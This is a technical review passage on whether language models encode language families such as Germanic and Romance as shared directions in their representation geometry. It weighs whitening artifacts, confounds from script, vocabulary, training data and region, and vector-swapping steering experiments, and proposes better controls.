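If the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, whitening halves the first number. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1) again, which are at right angles.

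*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists three properties that whitening guarantees for any data: the vectors have an average of zero, they have a variance of 1 in every direction with no correlations, and their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. So we can't learn anything about language by finding these properties in whitened vectors.

The requirement of right angles leaves the measure with one free number per dimension, or 4,096 for Llama-2 7B. Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 for convenience and say they have no principle for choosing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

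Whitening has some practical support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on output-word vectors found no meaningful features without it. Park, Choe and Veitch found that the causal inner product reflected the relationships between concepts in Gemma-2B while ordinary cosines didn't, though ordinary cosines worked fairly well in Llama-2.

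"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" studied 27 concepts, including four language contrasts, each estimated from 22 to 46 word pairs. In Llama-2, English→French overlapped with French→German and French→Spanish, and was nearly at right angles to German→Spanish. The overlaps are expected because French appears in both contrasts with opposite signs. Even if English, French and Spanish were unrelated, English→French and French→Spanish would have a cosine of −0.5.

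The right angle with German→Spanish is more interesting, because both contrasts go from a Germanic language to a Romance one. According to the decomposition,

English→French = a (f_Rom − f_Ger) + b (s_fr − s_en)

German→Spanish = a (f_Rom − f_Ger) + b (s_es − s_de)

The dot product is 2a² and each squared length is 2a² + 2b², so the cosine is again a²/(a² + b²). With a = 3 and b = 1, it would be 0.9, far from the 0 of a right angle. The family part therefore seems to be small in Llama-2's output-word vectors. It may still be present, because averages over so few words are noisy, and noise in the individual words pulls the cosine towards zero.

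### How a category should relate to its members

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended this approach to categories within categories. A direction for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Adding a vector v to the whitened hidden state changes the log-odds between two words by

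v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

For a mammal word and a bird word, this has to be zero. The direction for a category should therefore be at right angles to the differences among its members. So the "mammal" vector is the "animal" vector plus a part at right angles to it, as in the decomposition above with "animal" as the family. If the model can make the members of a category likely in any proportions, their vectors form a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four).

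In theory, every word in a category has the same dot product with the category's vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. For languages, this would mean that "Computer" is exactly as German as "Freund". Park and colleagues expect this equality to hold only approximately in real models.

They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a form of discriminant analysis. Adding the direction from plant to animal changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but changed those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. The standard deviation was about 1.2 in both cases, so individual mammal-reptile word pairs did shift, some toward the mammal and others toward the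 reptile. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

Related categories such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors, but these became nearly perpendicular when the researchers shuffled the output-word vectors among the words. This is good evidence of a shared part, because neither whitening nor high dimensionality would produce the similarity by itself.

Applied to languages, the theory predicts that a Germanic direction is at right angles to the difference between German and Dutch. Adding the Germanic direction should make words from all the Germanic languages more likely without favouring German over Dutch.

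### Eight languages in three models

Marinov and colleagues studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. This gave 28 contrasts, one for each pair of languages. They added three concepts unrelated to language identity, including male→female. They used translations of the same words as counterfactual pairs. The translations came from a bilingual dictionary for English, German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for the other four. They kept only words that each model represents as a single token.

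They first checked that each contrast had a stable direction. For each word pair, they estimated the direction from all the other pairs and projected the held-out pair's difference onto it. The projections averaged close to zero for random word pairs and were positive for most translation pairs. The effect was clear for English–French and German–English and weaker for Dutch–Swedish.

The Dutch and Swedish result may be weaker because, in this decomposition, the two languages have the same family part. Subtraction cancels it and leaves a squared length of 2b², while the squared length for English and French would be 2a² + 2b². With a = 3 and b = 1, these are 2 and 20. The contrast could also be weaker if the training data has less Dutch and Swedish text, or if there are fewer usable words.

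### Which contrasts overlap

Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Marinov and colleagues note that this can happen by default after whitening in many dimensions, so they focus on the exceptions, which they say follow known relationships between languages.

The decomposition predicts which of the 378 pairs formed by the 28 contrasts will be exceptions. The table gives the expected absolute value of the cosine if there is no family part and if there is a large one.

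| Pairs of contrasts | Number | No family part | a = 3, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a language in common | 168 | 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.95 |
| No common language, both between families | 72 | 0 | 0.9 |
| No common language, at least one within a family | 138 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 210 pairs with no language in common, 138 should be at right angles even if the family part is large, so finding that "most" of the 210 are nearly perpendicular is consistent with both a large family part and none at all. The other 72 pairs, such as English→French and German→Spanish, would distinguish these two cases. If their average cosine were 0.2, for instance, the family part would make up about a fifth of the squared length. Marinov and colleagues don't report the 72 pairs separately from the 138.

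Some overlaps have little to do with ancestry. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with a direction for capital letters, because German capitalises all nouns. Park, Choe and Veitch had found a similar overlap in Llama-2 for every language contrast except French→Spanish, where both languages have similar rules for capitals.

### French and Spanish on the Italian–Portuguese axis

Marinov and colleagues also ran the model on random Wikipedia passages and projected the resulting hidden states onto each contrast. As expected, contrasts involving French or Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones, while male→female and German→English did not. But Italian→Portuguese, which involves neither language, also separated them to some extent.

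A shared Romance part can't explain this, because it cancels when Italian is subtracted from Portuguese. The parts specific to those two languages remain, and in the simple decomposition they are at right angles to the parts specific to French and Spanish.

A likelier explanation is a subgroup within Romance. Spanish and Portuguese are both Iberian languages and are especially similar to each other. Suppose that they share an additional part of length c, at right angles to everything else. French→Spanish and Italian→Portuguese then both contain this part, and their cosine is

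c² / (c² + 2b²)

When c equals b, this is 1/3. The result is therefore evidence that related languages share structure, but within a smaller group than the whole Romance family. Similar spelling could also contribute, since many words are spelled the same in Spanish and Portuguese.

### The tetrahedron and the Germanic direction

Marinov and colleagues studied each family as a whole by building word sets for Germanic, Romance and each individual language, and whitening the vectors. In all three models, the four languages of a family formed a rough tetrahedron, with more similar languages closer together. The Germanic tetrahedron was roughly at right angles to the overall Germanic direction, and the Romance languages showed a similar pattern. Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models encode family membership and individual language as approximately separate factors.

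The tetrahedron alone is very weak evidence for this. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in the same plane, which is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions, so points representing four random lists of words would almost certainly form one too.

The right angle is not much better. Take four unrelated vectors, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Their average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and its dot product with the difference between the first two is

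¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0

The average is also perpendicular to the difference between every other pair, as the theory predicts for a family, even though these vectors share nothing. Languages with no family part would give the same result if their vectors were about equally long and roughly perpendicular. Random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.022.

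### Random words and Park's reply

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this criticism of both Park papers in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories also formed simplices and showed the predicted right angles. The animal categories did too when the researchers replaced the trained output-word vectors with random ones.

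They trace this to whitening. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than its vectors had dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors can be only approximately perpendicular, but they argue that this is enough to explain most of the published results.

In response to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the criticism, a reader repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. The random tokens also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is expected because whitened vectors have an average squared length of d, so the average of N unrelated words has a squared length of about d/N. For 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, this is about 20,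 or a length of 4.5. Words with something in common have a longer average because the common part doesn't cancel. The size of a simplex can therefore reveal shared structure even though its shape can't.

The critics also objected that the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, when opposites should point in opposite directions. Park replied that the critics' plot did not use an estimated vector for "joy". When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22. A positive value makes sense if both vectors contain an "emotion" part. Similarly, the vectors for German and Dutch can share a Germanic part even though the two languages are alternatives to each other.

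Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper has several. In one, a randomly chosen category replaces the true parent, and the cosine between that category's vector and the child-minus-category difference is far from zero. Park concludes from this that high dimensionality doesn't explain the right angles. This control is weak, because subtracting an unrelated vector p from the child's vector x makes the result point away from p. If x and p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between x − p and p is −0.71.

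Shuffling the output-word vectors among the words is a better control. The right angles remained after shuffling, which seems to support the critics. Park and colleagues explain that the word list for "animal" contains every word in the list for "mammal", and that this overlap produces right angles even when the vectors are random. To remove the effect, they estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70% of its words. The shuffled vectors were then no longer at right angles, with cosines of around −0.2, while the cosines for the real vectors stayed close to zero.

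This last control is a good answer to the claim that whitening and high dimensionality explain everything. In the real vectors, a child category contains about as much of its parent's direction as the theory requires, even when the two estimates use different samples of words. The fuller version of the criticism doesn't discuss this control. But the control doesn't answer the criticism of the simplices. Park argues that the theory gives the vectors meaningful lengths, from which simplices follow naturally, but this doesn't explain the nonsense simplices.

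### A fairer test of the Germanic direction

Marinov and colleagues don't report a shuffled or split version of their family analysis. It needs one because their Germanic word set contains the words of all four Germanic languages, so the same overlap between lists could produce the right angle.

There is a further problem if the family direction is close to a plain average of the four languages. Let m be the average of the language vectors v₁ to v₄. Then

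m · (v₁ − m) + … + m · (v₄ − m) = m · 4m − 4 m · m = 0

The four dot products always add up to zero, so their average says nothing about the languages. Only the differences between them are informative.

Leaving one language out would solve both problems. Researchers could estimate the Germanic direction from English, Dutch and Swedish words, then measure how much of it appears in German. They could repeat this for each language and average the results to get a score for the two families. They could then compute the same score for every other way of dividing the eight languages into two groups of four. There are 35 possible groupings, including the real families. If the real grouping scored highest, the p-value would be 1/35, or about 0.03, and a lower one would require more languages.

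### What the interventions add

Marinov and colleagues also added their contrast directions to the models' internal representations, at strengths from 0 to 1. As the strength increased, the log-odds moved fairly steadily towards the target word in each pair. For example, adding English→French would favour "maison" over "house". The effect on generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and how the model splits words into tokens.

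They see the change in log-odds as evidence that the directions reflect features that influence the model's predictions. If the vector is added to the last hidden state, as in the Park papers, this follows almost automatically. Adding α Σ⁻¹ γ_C, where γ_C is the contrast direction, changes the log-odds between two words by

α γ_Cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

This is α times the projection of the word pair onto the direction, and they had already measured that projection. Any pair with a positive projection must shift as expected, whatever the text, so the interventions add little to the earlier result.

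The smaller change in the generated text is also unsurprising, because making "maison" more likely relative to "house" doesn't make it the most likely word overall. In one example from Park, Choe and Veitch, a strong enough push along the male→female direction did change the most likely word after "Long live the" from "king" to "queen". But with a prompt that began "In a monarchy", the most likely word became "woman".

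The reported interventions use contrasts between individual languages, not the Germanic or Romance direction alone, so they can't show whether the part that a family shares has its own effect.

### From output words to hidden states

All these directions come from output-word vectors, whereas most work on language directions uses hidden states from middle layers. The theory behind the causal inner product depends on the direct link between the last hidden state and the output words. Middle-layer states pass through many more layers before they reach the output, so the covariance of the output-word vectors may be the wrong correction for them. Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

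Family structure may also vary across layers, since the language vectors in *CLaS-Bench* were least alike in Llama's late layers. If the family part shrinks towards the end of the network, where the model must produce words in one language, output-word vectors would be poorly suited to finding it. Researchers could check this by applying the decomposition to each language's mean hidden state on parallel text, layer by layer, which doesn't require a causal inner product.

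The choice of languages is another limitation. Two families allow only one comparison, so anything else that separates the two groups will look like part of the family difference. The Romance languages, for example, share a large vocabulary inherited from Latin. English complicates the comparison because it is Germanic but takes so many of its words from French and Latin. All eight languages are Indo-European, use the Latin alphabet and are widely spoken, so the results don't show whether a family part would persist across different scripts, as with Hindi and Urdu, or appear in a family with much less training data.

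## Ruling out script, vocabulary and amount of training data

A language model learns only from text, so common ancestry can affect its hidden states only through features of that text, such as similar grammar and similar words. Related languages also tend to share letters and word pieces, come from the same region and have similar amounts of text online, but unrelated languages can have these things in common too. If one of these similarities fully explained why the directions align, it would be wrong to call them "family directions".

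Rakshit and colleagues see the way a model splits text into tokens as a property of the model that helps produce the similarities they describe, rather than as a rival explanation. That is reasonable for describing the geometry, but a developer who wants to know whether a filter built for Hindi will work in Urdu needs to know whether the similarity depends on shared tokens, because Hindi and Urdu text have very few in common.

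### Script

Hindi and Urdu are close in several models despite their different scripts, and related languages in different scripts are also correlated in NLLB-200. Both results count against script as the whole explanation. Script alone would make Hindi resemble Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, but not Urdu. The NLLB-200 result is limited, however, because Mathewson gave the model a tag naming each word's language, so the model didn't need to infer the language from the letters. Two words in different scripts could end up close because the model has learned similar vectors for their tags.

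Hindi and Urdu are also an imperfect test, because neither uses the Latin alphabet. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) took Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts and in Latin letters, and averaged the differences into one vector per layer. When they added these vectors to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the model usually switched to Latin letters, even in languages with other scripts, such as Greek and Thai. The reverse vectors sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai script. They conclude that the vectors capture a coarse contrast between Latin and non-Latin writing.

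With English as the reference point, every non-Latin language's direction could include a step along this axis. Suppose that the first number in a direction is the script part, and that Hindi is (3, 2, 0) and Thai is (3, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is 9/13, or 0.69, although they share only the fact that they don't use Latin letters. If s is the script direction with length 1, researchers can remove it with

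d′ = d − (d · s) s

This leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which have a cosine of 0. The script axis probably doesn't explain the similarity of Hindi and Urdu, because Kirtane and Huang's clustering put Arabic and Thai in a different group. But the script axis could inflate their measured similarity. A pair such as Polish and Russian avoids this problem because only one of the languages uses Latin letters.

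### The same language in two scripts

Transliteration is a more direct test because it changes the script but not the language. Two transliteration studies reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted parallel sentences into Latin letters automatically. They then looked for neurons and sparse autoencoder features that were active mainly for one language, and compared the sets for the original and romanised text using Jaccard similarity:

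J(A, B) = number of units in both sets / number of units in either set

In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity was typically below 0.3 for languages with non-Latin scripts. Romanised Hindi even activated largely different units with accent marks than without them. The romanised text had almost no units in common with English, so the model didn't simply process it as English. The separation persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which could translate romanised text fairly well.

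Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common. Karne compared all the sparse autoencoder features active at the last token in five Gemma 3 models:

| Sentences compared | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
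| Unrelated Serbian sentences in two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

If the two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.58 means they share about 73% of their features. The similarity for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

The studies count different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a sentence activates 1,000 features in each script, and 750 are the same in both. If most of the features that mark the language are among the other 250, the language-specific sets will barely overlap even though the overall sets are similar. The shared features in Karne's test could mostly represent meaning, and averaging over parallel text largely removes meaning from a language direction. Serbian models are also trained on plenty of text in both scripts, whereas automatic romanisation can produce spellings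 that Hindi speakers rarely type.

The comparison between unrelated sentences is more informative about language directions than the headline result. Two unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts share more features (0.28) than unrelated Serbian and English sentences do (0.19), which suggests that some features mark Serbian in either script. The gap was much smaller in the largest model (about 0.21 versus 0.16). The evidence is modest because the comparison used only 30 sets of sentences.

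Verma and colleagues also found some support for relatedness when they trained linear probes to predict the family, grammar and sound system of languages from different sets of units. The units that stayed active after romanisation gave the best predictions. So script strongly affects which units mark a language, but information about its relatives seems to be concentrated in the units that stay active when the script changes.

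A difference in script doesn't fully rule out shared vocabulary either. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) applied a model's final step, which turns hidden states into word probabilities, to earlier layers. When Llama-2 7B translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi, pieces of the romanised word "darwaza" appeared before the Devanagari characters. The Urdu word for door is also "darwaza", so the model could be using the same word pieces internally for both languages. The romanised pieces mostly appeared in late layers, though, while Kirtane and Huang found Hindi and Urdu close together at layer 10 of 32.

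### Vocabulary

If shared tokens explained the similar directions, language pairs with more tokens in common would have more similar directions, and giving each language its own tokens would remove the similarity.

Shared vocabulary only partly matches shared ancestry. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026) compared the word pieces of 49 languages with Latin scripts. Vocabulary distance correlated at 0.33 with distance in the family tree, so each accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. On a scale where 1 means no shared word pieces, the average distance was 0.51 among Romance languages, 0.71 among Germanic languages and 0.82 between families. If vocabulary explains the shared directions, the Romance group should be much stronger than the Germanic group. Researchers could test this using directions measured from the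 average of all languages, since measuring from English would itself weaken the Germanic group.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, controlled vocabulary directly by training 24 small models, each on English and one other language. To separate the vocabularies, they renumbered the second language's tokens. If both languages used token 500 in a vocabulary of N tokens, the second language's became token 500 + N. The text and its division into tokens stayed the same. For each language pair, they trained one model in which the languages shared all the overlapping tokens, one in which they shared only those with similar meanings, one in which they shared only those with different meanings, and one in which they shared none.

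Sharing tokens was enough to create misleading similarities. When the only tokens English shared with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili had different meanings in the two languages, those tokens had more similar hidden states than tokens that meant the same thing. When the languages shared no tokens, tokens with the same meaning were still more alike than those with different meanings, by 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations. That gap was 1.3 to 5.1 standard deviations when the languages shared all the overlapping tokens or just those with similar meanings.

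Separate vocabularies also greatly reduced transfer from English. On XNLI, where guessing gives 33%, Spanish accuracy fell from 74.6% with full overlap to 42.7% with none, and German accuracy fell from 69.4% to 35.0%. Turkish scored 37.8% without shared tokens, so German gained no visible advantage from being related to English. These models had only 85 million parameters outside their token vectors, and larger ones may depend less on shared tokens.

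A study of Dutch and English, *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026), likewise found that words with the same spelling became less similar across the languages when each language had its own vocabulary entry for them. But neither study can show whether related languages share a direction, because a model with two languages has only one difference between language means and no second direction to compare it with.

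When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within sentences, many languages kept most of their language-specific units. Similarities were often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. These units therefore depend more on which tokens appear than on their order. Shuffling doesn't separate the effect of language family from that of shared vocabulary, because the shuffled sentences still contain all the shared words.

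### Do language directions point towards a language's tokens?

Kim and Lee looked for a link between language directions and vocabulary in six models, covering 268 layers by their count. They report an average accuracy of 99.8% for linear probes, which is higher than any of the averages they list for individual models (85.5% to 96.2%). Accuracy rose by 76.4 percentage points between the starting vectors and the output of the first layer.

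We can infer little about vocabulary from this jump, because the probes used only the last token. That token is often a full stop, which has the same starting vector in Spanish as in German. The first layer can add information from earlier tokens, so a probe could then recognise the language from ordinary differences in vocabulary.

Their alignment measure, Match@Peak, works as follows:

1. Take the probe's direction for each language at one layer.
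2. Compare it with the vector that the model uses to output each token, and assign the token to the language with the highest cosine similarity.
3. For each language, find the layer where it receives the most tokens.
4. At that layer, calculate the percentage of the language's assigned tokens whose text belongs to it.

The average over the five languages in Llama-3.1-8B was 15.0%. For Chinese, the figure was 16.43% in models trained on a substantial amount of Chinese and 3.90% in models trained mostly on English. Kim and Lee conclude that directions capture more than individual tokens and that the mix of training data shapes the geometry.

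Spanish, French and German all score 2% or less, partly because the measure identifies languages by their character sets and accents. "Niño" can count as Spanish, but "casa" can't. Most Spanish tokens have no accent, so even a perfect Spanish direction would score poorly.

The scores also need to be compared with chance. If the assignments were random, a language's score would equal its share of the vocabulary, so Chinese would score 16% in a model where 16% of tokens were Chinese and 4% in a model where 4% were. Models built for Chinese usually have more Chinese tokens, so the fourfold difference might come from the vocabularies alone. The averages also look close to chance. If the rules count 75% of all tokens as belonging to one of the five languages, random assignment gives an average of 75/5 = 15%, and all six models averaged between 14.3% and 15.3%. Dividing each score by the language's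 share of the vocabulary would show whether there is any alignment beyond chance.

Five languages are also too few to test for families. English and German are Germanic, Spanish and French are Romance, and Chinese is the only language outside Indo-European and the only one without a Latin script. Any difference between Chinese and the rest could reflect family, script or both. Even a perfect match to the two European families could be luck, since pairing the four languages at random would produce it one time in three.

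### Amount of training data

A model may represent two languages similarly because it has learned both well from plenty of training text, or because it has learned both poorly from very little. Either effect could be mistaken for the effect of language family, since related languages often have similar amounts of text.

In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) selected the neurons in Llama 3 8B that were active most often for each of 15 languages from seven families. They then compared how often the shared neurons fired in each pair of languages. Unexpectedly, Arabic scored higher with French (0.479), Chinese (0.487) and Japanese (0.492) than with Hebrew (0.470), a fellow Semitic language. Its score with Swahili was 0.161. Xu and colleagues attribute such results mainly to the distribution of languages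 in the training data.

Some languages score higher than others with almost every language, so each language's score with Arabic needs to be compared with its average. Across the 13 languages other than itself and Arabic, French averages 0.43 and Hebrew averages 0.21. French's score with Arabic is only 0.05 above its average, while Hebrew's is 0.26 above. The effect of relatedness is therefore clear for Hebrew, even though Arabic's highest raw scores are with unrelated languages.

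Swahili's closest match was Tagalog, at 0.371, although the two are unrelated. Both use Latin letters and have relatively little training text, and either similarity could explain the match. The study measures neurons rather than directions, and a model could use the same neurons for two languages whose average hidden states differ in other ways.

Meyer and Buys, in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, measured the effect of data more directly in nine models and 30 languages. For each language and layer, they averaged the cosine similarity between the hidden states of random pairs of tokens. A high average means that the hidden states point in similar directions, which makes the tokens harder to tell apart. Languages with less text tended to have higher averages in the final layer of every model. The rank correlation between the amount of text and this similarity was −0.95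 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. The hidden states of low-resource languages were also spread less evenly across the available dimensions, which Meyer and Buys describe as degeneration.

This can change the length of a language mean. If every hidden state is scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs of tokens is

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ · hⱼ = |m|²

where m is the mean of the N scaled hidden states. An average cosine of 0.16 gives a mean of length 0.4, and 0.36 gives a mean of length 0.6. Measures based on distance would pick up this difference even if the angles between languages stayed the same.

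The angles would also change if all low-resource languages collapsed towards the same region. If each collapsed towards its own region, the languages would look less alike. Meyer and Buys compared tokens only within each language, so their results don't distinguish these cases. Comparing the means of Wolof and Oromo would help, because they belong to different families and both have very little text.

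In Meyer and Buys's sample, the amount of training data is also confounded with language family and region. The 13 languages with the most text are 12 European languages and Turkish. The 12 with the least are all African, and most belong to the Niger-Congo family. Amharic departed from the trend, and Meyer and Buys attribute this to its script. It was the only language in the sample not written in Latin letters, and it shared no word pieces with the others, so the amount of data can't be the only influence on the geometry.

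### Region

People who live near each other borrow from each other's languages and also write about many of the same places and events. If this explains the shared directions, unrelated languages spoken near each other should have similar directions, and related languages spoken far apart should not.

Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, compared nine African languages with Danish, Finnish and Quechua in Gemma 4 31B. They translated the same sentences about African and Western cities, languages, foods and landmarks into each language. Subtracting the average for the Western sentences from the average for the African ones gave one direction per language. The table shows the average cosine similarities between these directions at two of the model's 60 layers:

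| Languages compared | Layer 19 | Layer 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Within Niger-Congo | 0.757 | 0.911 |
| Within Afro-Asiatic | 0.760 | 0.689 |
| Niger-Congo with Afro-Asiatic | 0.767 | 0.779 |
| Niger-Congo with the three controls | 0.280 | 0.799 |

At layer 19, African languages were as similar across families as within them, and much less similar to the controls. Said and Shock call this a regional semantic hub. At layer 59, the regional difference had disappeared for the Niger-Congo languages, but they were more similar to one another than to the Afro-Asiatic ones. In a comparison within Nigeria, the Niger-Congo languages Yoruba and Igbo were closer to each other than they were on average to Hausa, an Afro-Asiatic language, at 11 of 12 layers.

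These directions, however, reflect how the model represents African as opposed to Western content within a language, rather than the language itself. Both averages for Hausa come from Hausa text, so subtracting one from the other cancels whatever marks the text as Hausa. Translation quality could also affect the directions, because Said and Shock used machine translations without an independent human check.

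They used random directions as a control only in a separate experiment on English text. They built directions for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa from sentences about each country and added them while the model wrote. With the Nigerian direction, 89% of answers were scored as linked to Nigeria, compared with 8% for random directions of the same length. This is good evidence that the country directions affect what the model writes about, but it doesn't test the regional hub or any shared language direction.

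*Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) separates region from relatedness more directly. It compares how two older multilingual models relate word meanings in 81 languages, and includes both geographic distance and relatedness in the same analysis. More distantly related languages had less similar patterns in all areas of vocabulary, even after accounting for geography. Geographic distance mattered consistently for social and cultural words, but less consistently for other words. However, the study measures relatedness by the forms of words, so it doesn't separate ancestry from shared vocabulary.

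### A design that crosses the factors

No single pair of languages can rule out all these explanations. Researchers would need pairs for every combination of family, script and region:

| Example pair | Same family | Same script | Same region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Portuguese | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesian and Malagasy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hindi and Urdu | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turkish and Uyghur | Yes | No | No |
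| Finnish and Swedish | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turkish and Vietnamese | No | Yes | No |
| Hindi and Tamil | No | No | Yes |
| Georgian and Thai | No | No | No |

The average similarity of the four related pairs minus that of the four unrelated pairs estimates the effect of family, with script and region balanced. One pair per row is too few, because Spanish and Portuguese are much closer relatives than Indonesian and Malagasy. With many pairs, researchers could fit

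similarity(i, j) = aᵢ + aⱼ + F·family + S·script + R·region + V·token overlap + D·data gap

The terms aᵢ and aⱼ account for languages that are more or less similar to all the others than average, as French and Hebrew are in the neuron study. The data gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two languages' amounts of training text. F is the similarity associated with language family when the other factors are equal. The significance test for F should shuffle whole languages, for the same reasons as in other tables of language pairs.

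A smaller test could use seven northern European languages that Meyer and Buys place in the same data tier. All seven use Latin letters, but they belong to three groups, Germanic (Swedish, Danish and Norwegian), Finnic (Finnish and Estonian) and Baltic (Latvian and Lithuanian). Seven languages can be divided into one group of three and two groups of two in 105 ways. If the real grouping had the highest average similarity within groups, the p-value would be 1/105, or about 0.01. Shared vocabulary could still explain that result.

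The languages also need similar token counts, because a mean based on few tokens is noisy. Suppose two languages have the same direction, of length 1, and individual hidden states lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean. With N independent tokens per language, noise adds about 100/N to the squared length of each estimate. The expected cosine, which would be 1 without noise, is then about 0.5 with 100 tokens and 0.91 with 1,000. Sentences should also have similar numbers of tokens in each language, so that the averages cover similar positions in the text.

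For the transliteration test, researchers could romanise Hindi, Urdu and Tamil with the same scheme and compute new directions. To isolate an effect specific to related languages, they would subtract the rise in similarity between Hindi and Tamil from the rise between Hindi and Urdu. The subtraction is needed because transliteration may also raise similarity between unrelated languages. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) found that adding transliterated text to a model's training data raised the similarity even of randomly paired sentences.

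Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so using it would avoid the problem of unfamiliar spellings. Researchers could compute one direction from Serbian text in Latin letters and another from the same text in Cyrillic, then compare both with the directions for Slovenian, which uses Latin letters, and Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic. If script has more influence than relatedness, the Latin direction will be closer to Slovenian and the Cyrillic direction closer to Bulgarian. If relatedness has more influence, changing the script will make little difference to either comparison.

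Separating the effect of shared vocabulary from other influences probably requires training new models. Researchers could extend the method of Kallini and colleagues to Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish and Finnish, with equal amounts of text and no shared tokens. Any similarity between Spanish and Portuguese in the hidden states would then have to come from how they use words and grammar, since the model's input would contain no shared spelling.

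## Testing shared directions by intervention

Two directions can be similar because of a part that the model never uses. In the three-number example, most of the similarity between Spanish (0, 3, 1) and Portuguese (0, 3, 2) comes from the second number. If the later layers set the output language using the first and third numbers and ignore the second, the cosine similarity is still 0.96, but the shared part has no effect on what the model writes. To find out whether a shared part affects the output, researchers have to change the hidden states and look at what the model writes.

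The simplest way to test whether related languages share a direction is to swap their vectors. Researchers steer the model in one language with that language's own vector, then with a related language's vector, a distant language's vector and a random vector. All the vectors must have the same length, because a longer vector disturbs the model more, whatever its direction. The random vector shows how much effect a disturbance of that size has by itself.

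If a vector's effect depended only on how far it moved the hidden states along the language's own direction, the effect would be proportional to the vector's cosine similarity with that direction. The Portuguese vector would have 96% of the Spanish vector's effect on Spanish, and the Japanese vector would have 10%. A random vector in thousands of dimensions would have almost no effect.

### Swapping vectors in twelve languages

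Kirtane and Huang ran this test on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in several languages. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct six worked examples in English, then a question in one of 12 other languages. For each vector, they chose the layer, strength and token positions on 83 problems and measured accuracy on 84 others. This gives 1,008 answers across the 12 languages, including 336 in the four Romance languages (Catalan, French, Galician and Spanish).

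| Vector | Accuracy, 12 languages (%) | Correct answers | Accuracy, Romance only (%) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01 | 615 | 66.96 | 225 |
| The language's own | 65.87 | 664 | 72.32 | 243 |
| Nearest language's | 63.59 | 641 | 68.75 | 231 |
| Farthest language's | 62.10 | 626 | 68.15 | 229 |
| Random (average of three) | 62.43 | 629 | 67.46 | 227 |

A language's own vector contains something specific to that language. It beat the random vectors in 10 of the 12 languages, and its lead over them has a 95% interval of 1.3 to 5.5 points when each language counts as one observation. In eight languages, it was the best or joint best of all 12 languages' vectors, which chance alone would produce in only one or two.

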